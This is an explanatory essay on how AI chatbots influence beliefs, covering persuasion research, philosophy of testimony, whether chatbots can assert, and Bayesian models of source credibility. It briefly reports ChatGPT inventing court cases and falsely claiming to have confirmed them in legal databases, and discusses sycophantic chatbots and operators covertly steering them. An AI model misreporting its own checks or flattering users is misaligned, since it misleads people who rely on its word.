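# How AI systems influence people: argument, trust and relationships

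## Being moved by an argument and being moved by its source

Persuasion means changing a person's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication. Social psychologists have studied it seriously since the 1920s, almost always as something people do to other people. Conversations with AI chatbots now change people's minds too, and researchers have begun to measure by how much. Researchers in both areas ask how much of the change comes from the reasons given and how much comes from their source.

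Suppose a city plans a bus lane along a main road, and a resident thinks it 30% likely that the lane will shorten journeys. Then she hears that it will, perhaps from a stranger at the bus stop, a traffic engineer, a close friend or a chatbot. The words are the same each time, but few people would expect her to end up with the same estimate. The engineer has probably seen what other bus lanes did. The friend may know no more about traffic than the stranger, but she likes him and has believed him about other things. The chatbot can draw on a great deal of writing about traffic, and she may have no idea how reliable it is about this road.

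Any of the four could also give her a reason. The engineer might add that buses on that road spend a third of each trip queuing behind cars, and that the lane would let them pass the queue. The resident could then assess that reason separately from the person who gave it, for example by timing the buses herself.

### Testimony, credibility, trust and reliance

All four sources give the resident testimony, which means telling someone that something is true. The engineer's reason also includes testimony, because the resident has only the engineer's word for the figure of a third. Arguments from other people nearly always include some testimony, which is a problem for any theory that treats argument and testimony as separate.

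Source credibility is how expert and honest an audience believes a source to be. A Macmillan textbook defines it similarly. Because it depends on what the audience believes, an engineer with an excellent forecasting record has little credibility with a resident who takes her for a lobbyist.

Trust is harder to define. Here it means willingness to accept what a source says without checking it. This is close to the philosopher Nguyen's account in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, in which to trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), says that psychologists more often define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. It also reports the philosophical objection that people cannot trust a machine, because trust requires goodwill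 or commitment from the trusted party. On that view, the resident can rely on a chatbot only as she relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that, even if this is right, people may still treat chatbots as things to trust, and it seems they do. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

Reliance is acting on a source's advice, whatever one feels about the source, so a person can rely on a source without trusting it. In Nguyen's example, a walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes doesn't trust the ground and tests it before each step, but she still puts her weight on it because there is nowhere else to step.

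People can also rely on chatbots they don't trust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students about explanations from people and from AI. The students trusted their teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them, for fear of looking incompetent. They doubted the AI's accuracy but used it anyway because it was private and always available. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. Interviews with eight volunteers cannot show how common this is, or establish the researchers' conclusion that separate factors drive trust and reliance. But Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. People also sometimes say they trust a system and then don't use it.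 A survey in which most people say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence that chatbots don't influence them.

The last term is relational influence, which comes from the bond between source and person rather than from the reasons given. It is hard to identify in the friend's case because an observer would see the same change whether or not the bond caused it. If the resident moves towards his view because he has usually been right about the city, she is using his record as evidence. If she moves because disagreeing with him would feel like a small disloyalty, his influence is relational.

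### Two routes to a changed mind

By the 1970s, research on persuasion had produced conflicting results. For example, expert speakers were more persuasive than non-experts in some experiments, equally persuasive in others, and less persuasive in a few. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that the studies had mixed up two processes. Their theory, set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), takes its name from "elaboration", the extent to which a person thinks carefully about information relevant to the issue.

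On the central route, people examine the arguments, compare them with what they already know and judge their merits. On the peripheral route, their attitude changes without that scrutiny in response to a simple cue, such as an expert or attractive speaker, the number of arguments, or a pleasant feeling that becomes attached to the proposal. People take the central route only when they are both motivated and able to think the matter through. Personal relevance raises motivation, while distraction or ignorance of the subject lowers ability. A resident who rides that bus daily and has a quiet evening will probably work through the point about queues. If she lives across town, or is minding a toddler while the engineer talks, she may accept the point because she assumes an engineer would know.

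Petty and Cacioppo describe the two routes as the extremes of a continuum. The peripheral route can involve some thinking. A listener who reasons that a speaker must be honest because he is arguing against his own interest has thought about the speaker rather than the proposal. People using the central route can still reach a wrong answer, since they can think hard in a biased way, for example when a possible conclusion threatens them.

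According to the theory, attitudes that people form by the central route should also last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better. The proposed reason is that thinking an argument through connects the new attitude to many things the person already believes, while an attitude based on a cue has little to support it.

Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. In systematic processing, people put effort into examining a message. In heuristic processing, they apply simple rules learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right" or "people generally agree with people they like". These rules save effort but are less accurate, so the theory predicts that people will drop them when being right matters. Later versions differ from Petty and Cacioppo's model mainly in that both kinds of processing can run fully at once, and can reinforce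 each other or clash.

Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the idea on 183 students. Each read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular position, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Some students expected to discuss that topic at a later session, while the others expected to discuss a different one. Those who expected to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the speaker's likability had no reliable effect on them. The others changed their opinions more when the speaker was likable, and the number of arguments had no reliable effect.

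Chaiken had the students telephoned about ten days later, supposedly for a campus opinion survey. Among students with little at stake, the change produced by the likable speaker had shrunk from 2.59 to 1.65 points on a 15-point scale. Among those who had expected a discussion, it had persisted. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. According to the theory, involvement alters the effects of likability and of the number of arguments, but neither of those differences between the groups was statistically significant.

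In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann had undergraduates read a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments and with either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens as endorsers. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, and the endorser mattered more to those with low involvement.

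### Is the source just another piece of evidence?

Varying the strength of the arguments was a good choice, because the number of arguments can persuade people by either route, even if they count the arguments without reading them. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a rule of thumb that "length implies strength", and cite an experiment in which people who seemed to be following simple rules agreed more with nine arguments than with three.

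Whether something counts as an argument or a cue depends on the person looking at it. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an imagined cigarette advertisement that has riders in mountain scenery and the headline "20 reasons". A smoker over fifty might study the twenty statements for health information, while a teenage non-smoker might just be impressed that there are twenty. For a teenage smoker who cares about looking tough, the scenery is itself relevant information about the product.

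Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, went further and denied that there are two processes. Their example is Dr Smith, an environmental specialist who says that the refrigerant freon destroys the ozone layer and that governments should ban it. One listener believes that anything that destroys the ozone layer should be banned, learns from Smith that freon does, and concludes that freon should be banned. Another believes that experts' opinions are valid, notes that Smith is an expert, and reaches the same conclusion. Both reason from a general premise and a particular fact to a conclusion. On this account, expertise is evidence, and so is friendship for anyone who believes that friends give good advice.

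If they are right, there must be another reason why uninvolved people respond to sources and involved people to arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson argue that the experiments made source information easier to process. They reviewed 13 prominent studies and judged that the cue was easier to process than the arguments in every one, and it was never presented after the arguments. People who cared little may have used whatever took the least effort.

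They tested this by making the source information long. Students read a full-page résumé of a Mr Whittaker, which presented him as a specialist in either university curricula or physical education, and then read his letter in favour of compulsory final exams. On a scale from −4 to 4, students who thought the exams might come to their own university averaged 0.22 when he was the relevant expert and −0.95 when he was not. Among students who thought the exams would affect only distant universities, his expertise made no reliable difference. This reverses the usual finding, since the students with a personal stake were the ones who responded to the source. In further experiments, all the students had a personal stake, and some had to rehearse a nine-digit number while reading. This distraction removed the expert's advantage when the résumé was long, but not when it was only two sentences.

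These experiments seriously weaken the idea that attending to the source is the lazy option. They also weaken the claim about durability. In one of the studies behind that claim, strong arguments always came from a prestigious source and weak ones from an unprestigious source, so the lasting change might have come from careful thought about either the arguments or the source. The single-process model is less able to account for feeling. "My friend is usually right about the city" can serve as a premise about the bus lane, but "I would hate to fall out with him" can't, because it has no bearing on journey times. The division between routes is probably best treated as two separate questions about how carefully the person thought and whether what moved her bore on the truth of the claim.

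### How a chatbot is built, and who can steer it

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly computing which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Its developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of numbers to improve its predictions. Much of the training that follows uses human ratings. People compare the model's answers, and the training makes answers like the ones they prefer more likely, though people do not always prefer the true answer. Whoever offers the chatbot to the public can also write a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see.

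The developer controls all of this. An operator, a business or organisation that builds a service on a developer's model, usually controls only the system prompt. However, some developers sell further training, and an operator can retrain a model whose internal numbers are public. A transport company could add one sentence to the system prompt telling its chatbot to speak well of the bus lane, and the resident would have no easy way to know.

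The Oxford researcher Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute and others with more than 42,000 participants. Training models to be persuasive after their initial training increased their persuasiveness more than using a larger model did, and so did prompting them to pack their answers with information.

### How experiments measure persuasion

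Researchers typically ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, have them talk with a chatbot instructed to change their view, and then ask again. They need a control group because answers drift on their own. Suppose two groups of residents both start with an average agreement of 30 out of 100 that the bus lane will shorten journeys. One group discusses the lane with a chatbot and ends at 42. The other discusses cooking and ends at 32. The percentage-point effect is the 10-point difference between the groups afterwards, not the 12 points that the first group moved. Simon gives about 10 points as the average in the AI Security Institute's experiments. That average could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest not at all.

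To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a standard deviation of 25.7 points when 90 students rated their confidence in answers to reasoning questions on a scale from 0 to 100. If residents' beliefs about the bus lane spread as widely, a 10-point effect would be 10 ÷ 25.7, or about 0.39 standard deviations. A shift of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 would be nearly the same size, at 0.4 standard deviations. However, in a group whose answers spread only half as widely, the same 10 points would count as an effect twice as large.

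Jones and colleagues point out another limit of most such experiments with chatbots. Participants usually meet an anonymous chatbot once, for a few minutes, whereas people outside the laboratory return to the same service repeatedly. The experiments would understate how far chatbots can move people if familiarity builds trust, but overstate it if people learn from experience which advice to ignore.

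## When is someone's word a good reason to believe?

An experiment can show how far the resident's estimate moved after she heard about the bus lane, but not whether it should have moved. That depends on when another person's word is a good reason to believe something, which philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century. The answer affects nearly everything people know, since most people rely on others even for facts such as when they were born and what their kidneys do.

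### Does a hearer need reasons to trust the speaker?

David Hume held that people should rely on reports only because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid disagreed. He argued that if belief in other people's word came from reasoning and experience, it would grow along with them, but it is strongest in small children and experience then restrains it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes his conclusion that nature means people to rely on others' reason before they can rely on their own.

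Philosophers who follow Hume are called reductionists because they think the right to believe a speaker comes entirely from perception, memory and inference. The resident hears the engineer, remembers how such reports have turned out and infers that this one is probably true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable. Those reasons cannot ultimately rest on other testimony, and the hearer must have no unanswered reason for doubt.

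Global reductionists ask for reasons to think testimony in general is reliable, which is very hard to establish. Someone who checks Alice's reports by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, soon has to go back to Alice or find another witness. Nobody has time to confirm much history or medicine in person. A single verdict on all testimony would also mean little, because people report their own taste in music far more reliably than they report on politics. Elizabeth Fricker's local reductionism avoids these problems because it requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer needs to know only that he is usually right about such things, and she can check that by visiting and seeing his pets.

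Non-reductionists think that hearers have a right to believe what people tell them unless they have an unanswered reason for doubt. C.A.J. Coady argued, roughly, that nobody could learn the language of a community whose reports bore no regular relation to the facts, so if people understand one another, much of what they say must be true. Tyler Burge argued that an intelligible message that someone presents as true seems to come from a rational mind, and that rational minds tend towards truth, so the hearer may accept the message until something counts against it.

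Young children are a problem for reductionists. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to gather independent evidence that her parents are reliable, yet she surely learns from them. Fricker answers that adults need positive reasons to believe what they are told, but young children don't. This gives the right result for children, but it concedes Reid's point that trust begins before we have evidence that others are reliable.

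Directions from a stranger raise a similar problem. A traveller in a new country asks a man where her hotel is, and he says it is three blocks down the road. She seems entitled to believe him, though she knows almost nothing about him or about how honestly people there answer such questions. Kenyon, defending local reductionism, replies that she can draw on the context. For example, she might reason that he probably lives nearby and has nothing to gain by misleading her.

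Other cases count against non-reductionists. A reader finds a claim by an anonymous blogger on a random website and has no particular reason to doubt it. A presumptive right would allow her to believe it, which looks gullible. In Jennifer Lackey's example, aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and to describe hungry tigers eating some of their friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but he also has no idea whether the marks mean what they would in English, or whether aliens write such things as jokes. Lackey concludes that he shouldn't believe it, and that hearers therefore need positive reasons to believe what they are told.

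Christopher Green replies with a parallel case about sight. A person suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place and sees objects through what looks like a window but could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she may believe what she sees without first ruling out a screen, Green asks, why may the finder not believe the notebook? One could also accept the parallel and conclude that she too should wait to believe until she has ruled out the screen.

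The notebook example is useful because it removes everything adults normally know about speakers. The traveller knows a good deal about people who give directions, so she may meet the reductionist's demand without thinking about it. The two sides have also come to agree more in practice. Fricker requires hearers to watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy, and Goldberg and Henderson answer that non-reductionists can require the same. But neither side can rely too much on this watchfulness, because some psychological research suggests that people are poor at spotting false statements, although other researchers dispute that.

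### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think these accounts miss what is special about telling. On their assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something vouches for it, and taking this responsibility itself helps give the hearer a reason to believe. Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* gives the example of a man whose friend Frost tells him that Shakespeare's diaries aren't in the library. If Macy challenges the man, he can say that Frost told him so, and Frost then has to give the reasons. If the man had instead relied on the library catalogue, he would have to defend his conclusion himself. Supporters of the assurance view argue that hearers could not pass challenges back to the speaker in this way if testimony were merely evidence.

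Moran compares an assurance to a promise. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, finds that the comparison fails in several ways. A promise takes effect only if the other person accepts it, but an assurance doesn't need to be accepted. A half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one, whereas a half-hearted assurance gives a weaker reason to believe. A careless promise still binds the person who made it, while a careless assurance may give no good reason to believe at all.

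That last difference leads to the main objection. Suppose a neighbour sincerely assures the resident that the bus lane will save ten minutes. He is happy to answer for the claim, but he is usually wrong about traffic. His assurance entitles her to blame him later, and may even make it rude to doubt him, but it doesn't make the claim any more likely to be true. As Schmitt reads him, Moran replies that an assurance gives the hearer a reason of some kind, and that whether the reason is a good one depends on the speaker's sincerity, knowledge and reliability. But then her reason to believe the claim seems to come entirely from those qualities and not from the assurance.

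On Hinchman's account, assurance can give a listener more than knowledge of what the speaker believes. In a case that Nickel develops, Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still safe to eat, and a brain scanner shows him that Serena believes they are. Henrik has just had food poisoning and wants stronger evidence than Serena would need for herself. Serena can take his standards into account when she tells him the food is safe, but her belief alone doesn't reflect them. Other philosophers argue that speakers who expect others to hold them to account take more care over what they say. Both replies connect assurance with truth by making it a sign that the speaker is careful, which looks a lot like evidence. The argument from accountability also works only for a speaker who has something to lose.

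### Should an expert's view replace one's own?

A hearer who has good reason to believe an expert must still decide what to do with her own opinion. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons people would otherwise act on. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator, for instance, should not weigh his ruling against their original arguments. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. On her view, called preemptionism, the word of someone better placed to know should replace a person's own reasons on the question.

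The argument for this rests on track records. Suppose the traffic engineer gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no forecasts right, the resident gets 70 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 forecasts, and the engineer will be right on about 27 of those. If the resident sides with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will get about 80 forecasts right. If she always follows the engineer, she will get 90 right.

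But she need not choose at random. She might know that a large school on the road is about to close, and that the engineer hasn't heard. If she could identify all seven disagreements in which she was right, she would reach 97. Defenders of the total evidence view, including Lackey, therefore say that a person should give an expert's opinion great weight but add it to her other reasons instead of replacing them. They add that preemption can trap people. A cult member who has given up her own reasons in favour of the leader's has little left to help her notice that he is a fraud. The total evidence view seems right in principle, but how much it helps depends on whether laypeople can tell when they are right and the expert is wrong, and people who are sure they can are often mistaken.

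### Can a chatbot give its word?

In the broad sense, a chatbot gives testimony whenever it tells someone something as true. Many philosophers use a narrower sense, in which only a speaker who can make assertions can testify. People certainly behave as if chatbots can testify in this sense too. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) distinguishes informants, whom people challenge and whose corrections they accept, from mere sources such as thermometers, which people only check for accuracy. Users challenge chatbots and accept their corrections all the time, though this doesn't prove that users are right to treat chatbots as informants.

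Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give arguments for and against the view that chatbots make assertions. In its favor, chatbots exist partly because their output is informative often enough to be useful. They also seem to use words in different ways, such as stating, asking and pretending, and anyone who complains that a chatbot "hallucinates" assumes that it was presenting something as fact. Chatbots can also defend, explain or withdraw a claim, as people expect of someone who has asserted something. Against the view, assertion seems to require a speaker who has understanding, is capable of beliefs and intentions, has some grasp of what the hearer thinks, and is subject to the norms of assertion.

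Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, focus on those norms. For a speaker to make assertions, they argue, its outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may allow a model to meet it, but the model still fails the second, because a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. They give the example of a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The thermometer responds to criticism, but it has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm, and they see little reason to think that chatbots have any.

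Others look for a category in between. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) propose "quasi-testimony". A machine gives quasi-testimony when its designers have built it to produce words that seem enough like testimony to the hearer and that follow a norm similar to those for human testimony in the same setting. A recorded gate announcement at an airport is one example. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) proposes a separate concept for conversational systems whose statements reach people with no other human directly involved.

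Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues instead that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless and that users engage in make-believe. Users can still learn from it, just as someone told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines Italy as a boot and learns where the town is. Mallory meant the theory only for the chatbots of the time, and it gives users no way to decide which claims also hold in real life. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), discussing a similar theory by Ruyant, points out that the same sentence can be correct within the make-believe and false about the world. Williams and Bayne reject fictionalism and call chatbots "proto-assertors", borderline cases that they compare to children still learning to assert.

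Much of this matters less to the resident than it might seem. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated airport announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks a traveller who discovers that a machine is speaking has as much reason to believe the announcement as before, because it passes on something known.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) disagree in *The Testimony Gap*. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that to assert something is to accept responsibility for defending it. Since machines can't be responsible for anything, their outputs justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. One proposal treats the machine as a proxy for such a person, like a child whose father sends her to the shop to ask for flour. A bus company could accept responsibility for everything its chatbot says about fares. The developer of a general chatbot is more like the maker of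 a thermometer, who, as Freiman and Miller observe, may vouch for the instrument but not for a particular reading. When a general chatbot says that the bus lane will shorten journeys, probably nobody vouches for that claim.

It seems the resident can have a reason to believe the chatbot even without an assurance. Tree rings are a good reason to believe that a tree is eighty years old, and nobody has to vouch for them. But without an assurance she can't refer challenges back to the source of the claim, so if she repeats it at a public meeting she will have to defend it herself.

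She also can't easily presume that what the chatbot says is true. Burge's argument for that presumption assumed that intelligible messages come from rational minds, and a language model produces intelligible messages whether or not it has one. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* says that a model inherits the artifacts of human testimony without its standing. For a newcomer, a chatbot is a little like the aliens' notebook, because both offer fluent English from an unfamiliar source. But a regular user can remember how the chatbot's earlier answers turned out, which is the kind of reason a local reductionist asks for.

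### Can a chatbot be an authority?

A chatbot with a good enough record might be more than an ordinary source. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, follows the philosopher Rico Hauswald in arguing that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities". On this view, an authority must be much better placed than the user to reach the truth in some domain and able to help the user reach it, but it need not have beliefs. A system that reads scans more accurately than doctors might qualify. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) rejects the idea and denies that any AI system can have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that chatbots increasingly meet standards of knowledge based on reliability but fail those that require a grasp of the reasons. Reliability is surely what counts for a patient who only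 wants to know whether she has a tumour, but a medical student who wants to understand the diagnosis also needs the reasons.

Lange argues against letting such a system's verdict replace the user's own reasons. Users may assume that an accurate system has already considered everything they know. A doctor who gives up her own reasoning to adopt an unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasoning to support it. Under Lange's alternative, users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference when the question falls outside the domain in which the system has proved itself, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence that the system plausibly missed. In practice, this differs from preemption only in these exceptions. They suit a scanner that does one job, but are much harder to apply to a general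 chatbot, which answers questions about tumours, fares and bus lanes in the same window and doesn't mark where its tested competence ends.

### Magnus's five methods

In *On trusting chatbots* (2025), Magnus asks whether the methods people use to judge unfamiliar claims online also work on chatbots. He examines five methods and finds serious problems with each. Most of his examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, and some of his premises fit current chatbots better than others do.

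Magnus begins with authority, the practice of believing a claim because it comes from an established source, and argues that a chatbot could never be such a source. He says its output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning words produced with no concern for whether they are true. In his view, a chatbot has a model of what people say but no model of the world they are talking about. If it learned chess from everything people have written about the game, it might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer.

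Magnus considers a counterexample in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on records of Othello games and found evidence that it represented the state of the board internally. He replies that a chatbot's model of Othello would be only part of its model of all discourse, so unrelated talk could always cause it to make mistakes. He also cites two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

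That last limitation has largely gone. Chatbots in 2026 can search the web and link to what they find, and Magnus says that proper citation requires looking things up. His claim that chatbots have no model of the world is still in dispute. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Millière and Buckner, describes an intense debate between those who credit the models with human-like capacities and those who see shallow pattern matching. His charge that chatbots are indifferent to truth is a weaker objection, since a thermometer is useful without caring about the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn also note that training for correctness may give a model's outputs the function of being true. Magnus has a better argument against treating chatbots as authorities in general. No single figure describes how reliable they are, because accuracy varies with the product, version, topic and wording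 of the question, and developers keep changing the models.

Magnus's objection holds completely for the next method, judging a claim by the plausibility of its style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, because people tend to learn a field's language along with its content. A language model can acquire the language without the knowledge, so its style is no sign that a claim is true. Better models, if anything, make this problem worse. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the more persuasive a system becomes, the more easily people mistake fluency for reliability. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues add in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that smooth conversation encourages trust, while the models' hidden data and workings make it hard to tell how much trust is warranted.

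A reader can also ask whether the content is plausible. ChatGPT told Magnus that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C.I. Lewis, which the name alone shows to be wrong. This check can catch absurd answers, but Magnus denies that it can support believable ones, because a chatbot gives no sign of whether it is guessing. Current chatbots often do express doubt, so the premise now depends on whether that doubt appears where the errors are, which experiments would need to test.

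Magnus's fourth method, which he calls calibration, is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it about the rest. (The word more often refers to the match between how far people rely on a source and how often it is right.) This works with a human expert because it would be a coincidence if her knowledge ended exactly where the listener's did. But ChatGPT could give a good account of the well-known argument from inductive risk and then a terrible one of the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which appears in only a handful of papers. The example suggests that people's tests will tend to make a chatbot look better than it is on obscure subjects, because people mostly test it on familiar ones, which are also the ones most written about.

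The last method is sampling, which means believing only what several sources agree on. Asking several chatbots adds little, since they learned from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes. Magnus asks why a reader who is going to consult traditional sources as well would use a chatbot at all. One decent reason now is that a chatbot can find those sources in seconds.

This suggests the best reply to Magnus, whose methods are mostly ways of deciding whether to take a chatbot's word. A chatbot can now also give readers the means to check a claim for themselves. If it links to a study, the reader can open the study, and the people who wrote it can answer for it. If it writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a separate program can check every step. The reader then relies on the checker, whose reliability people can establish independently, as they would a thermometer's.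 She still has to make sure that the study supports the sentence with the link, and that the formal statement says what the chatbot's English summary says.

Magnus partly anticipates this. He points out that checking takes time and attention, and that most people came to rely on websites without comparing them with older media. If nobody opens a link, it only adds to the answer's plausible style. Some claims also have nothing to check them against. A chatbot can direct the resident to studies of bus lanes in other cities, but no study or program can confirm its forecast for her own road before the lane opens. Until then, she has to go by how often similar forecasts have come true.

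## Calculating how much weight a source deserves

The resident can judge roughly how reliable a source is from its past forecasts. She can then use probability theory to calculate how far a new report should move her 30% estimate, if she makes some simplifying assumptions about what unreliable sources do.

### A source that either knows or guesses

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proposed a model for scientific instruments that also suits human sources. In the model, a source is either fully reliable or fully unreliable, and the listener doesn't know which. A reliable source correctly reports whether a claim is true, while an unreliable one answers without regard to the truth, as if by tossing a coin. Few real sources fit either type, but the listener's uncertainty about which type she faces can represent the partial reliability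 of ordinary people.

The calculation needs three numbers. The first, h, is the probability the listener gave the claim before hearing the report. The second, r, is the probability that the source is reliable, and the third, a, is the probability that an unreliable source would assert the claim anyway.

Suppose a stranger tells the resident that the bus lane will shorten journeys, and that h is 0.3, r is 0.2 and a is 0.5. In 1,000 situations like this one, the claim is true in 300. The stranger is reliable in 60 of those and asserts it. In the other 240 he is unreliable and asserts it half the time, which adds 120, so there are 180 true assertions. The claim is false in 700 situations. In 140 of them he is reliable and denies it, and in the other 560 he asserts it half the time, which makes 280 false assertions. Of the 460 assertions in total, 180 are true, so the resident should move from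 30% to about 39%. In general:

P(claim | report) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / [h(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − h)(1 − r)a]

The left side is the probability of the claim given the report. If the traffic engineer makes the same claim and the resident thinks the engineer is 80% likely to be reliable, the formula gives about 0.79.

The number a can matter as much as r, though it is easy to overlook. Suppose r is still 0.2. If an unreliable source would make the claim only one time in ten, perhaps because it is against his interests, the report raises the resident's probability to 0.60. If he would make it nine times in ten, her probability rises only to 0.35. If an operator has instructed a chatbot to praise the bus lane, a is close to 1, though a resident who doesn't know about the instruction will probably assume a lower value.

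### Gaining credibility by agreeing

The report should also change what the resident thinks of the source. Only 60 of the stranger's 460 assertions come from situations where he is reliable, so her estimate of his reliability should fall from 20% to 13%. The general formula has the same denominator as before, which simplifies to rh + (1 − r)a:

P(reliable | report) = rh / [rh + (1 − r)a]

Suppose r and a are both 0.5. If the resident already thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true, hearing it from the source raises her estimate of the source's reliability from 0.50 to about 0.64. If she thinks it is 30% likely, her estimate falls to about 0.38. Her estimate rises whenever h is greater than a, that is, when she thinks the claim is more likely to be true than an unreliable source is to assert it.

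An unlikely claim therefore doesn't always count against its source. Richard Price pointed out in the eighteenth century that a newspaper report is enough to establish which number won a lottery, however large the lottery. With a million tickets, h is one in a million, but so is the chance that a newspaper printing numbers at random would print that one. The report therefore leaves the newspaper's credibility unchanged, and a reader who thinks the newspaper is 90% likely to be reliable can be about 90% sure of the number.

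A source can gain a lot of credibility by agreeing with its audience. Suppose a newspaper columnist makes three unrelated claims that the resident can't check but already thinks are 90% likely. With a at 0.5, her estimate of his reliability rises from 0.50 to 0.64, then 0.76, then 0.85. If he then says that the bus lane will shorten journeys, her belief in that claim rises from 0.30 to 0.84. If he had made this claim first, it would have risen only to 0.56.

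This is reasonable if her 90% beliefs are well founded and she reached them independently of him. She is then testing a source on what she already knows, which Magnus called calibration. If she got those beliefs from the columnist's own newspaper, his agreement is almost no evidence that he is reliable. It is also no evidence if he adapts his claims to his readers, because he would then have made them whether or not they were true. In that case a is close to 1, and since h can't exceed 1, agreeing with her can't make him more credible. The same goes for a sycophantic chatbot, provided the user realises it is sycophantic.

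Experiments suggest that people judge sources by what they claim. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues asked 131 people to rate how reliable various speakers were, before and after reading a claim by each. One speaker, for example, recommended either plenty of fluids (expected) or valium (unexpected) for a bad cough. Expected claims raised the ratings by about 0.45 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.1. In a repeat with 79 new participants, expected claims had a similar effect, but unexpected claims lowered ratings by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. The evidence that expected claims raise a source's credibility is therefore stronger than the evidence that unexpected ones lower it.

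When several independent sources make the same unlikely claim, the model predicts that the first source will seem less reliable at first, then more reliable as others agree. With h at 0.3 and both r and a at 0.5, the first source's probability of being reliable drops from 0.50 to 0.38 after it makes the claim, then rises to 0.53 when a second source agrees and to 0.61 after a third. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found this pattern in 100 people who read that an economist was certain the stock market would crash within six months. After her forecast, participants thought a crash more likely but the economist less reliable. When two more economists agreed, participants thought the first one more reliable than before, although she had said nothing new.

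### When the update locks in error

For a single report, both formulas follow from the rules of probability, so anyone who accepts the three starting numbers should accept the results. Problems arise when a listener keeps updating her trust without ever finding out who was right. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) distinguish updating trust by outcomes from updating it by beliefs. People can learn how accurate a pregnancy test is because they eventually find out who was pregnant. A listener who updates by beliefs has no such check, so she judges each report by the same belief that the report should help correct.

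Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated listeners who revise their trust in a source according to how well its reports fit their beliefs. Each listener started by assuming that the source had a 66% chance of being right each time, then received ten reports. These listeners ended with beliefs about as accurate as those of listeners who never revised their trust, and slightly less accurate when the source was better than chance. They did somewhat better only if they started out knowing how often such claims are true. People's beliefs can therefore help them identify good sources only if those beliefs are already fairly accurate.

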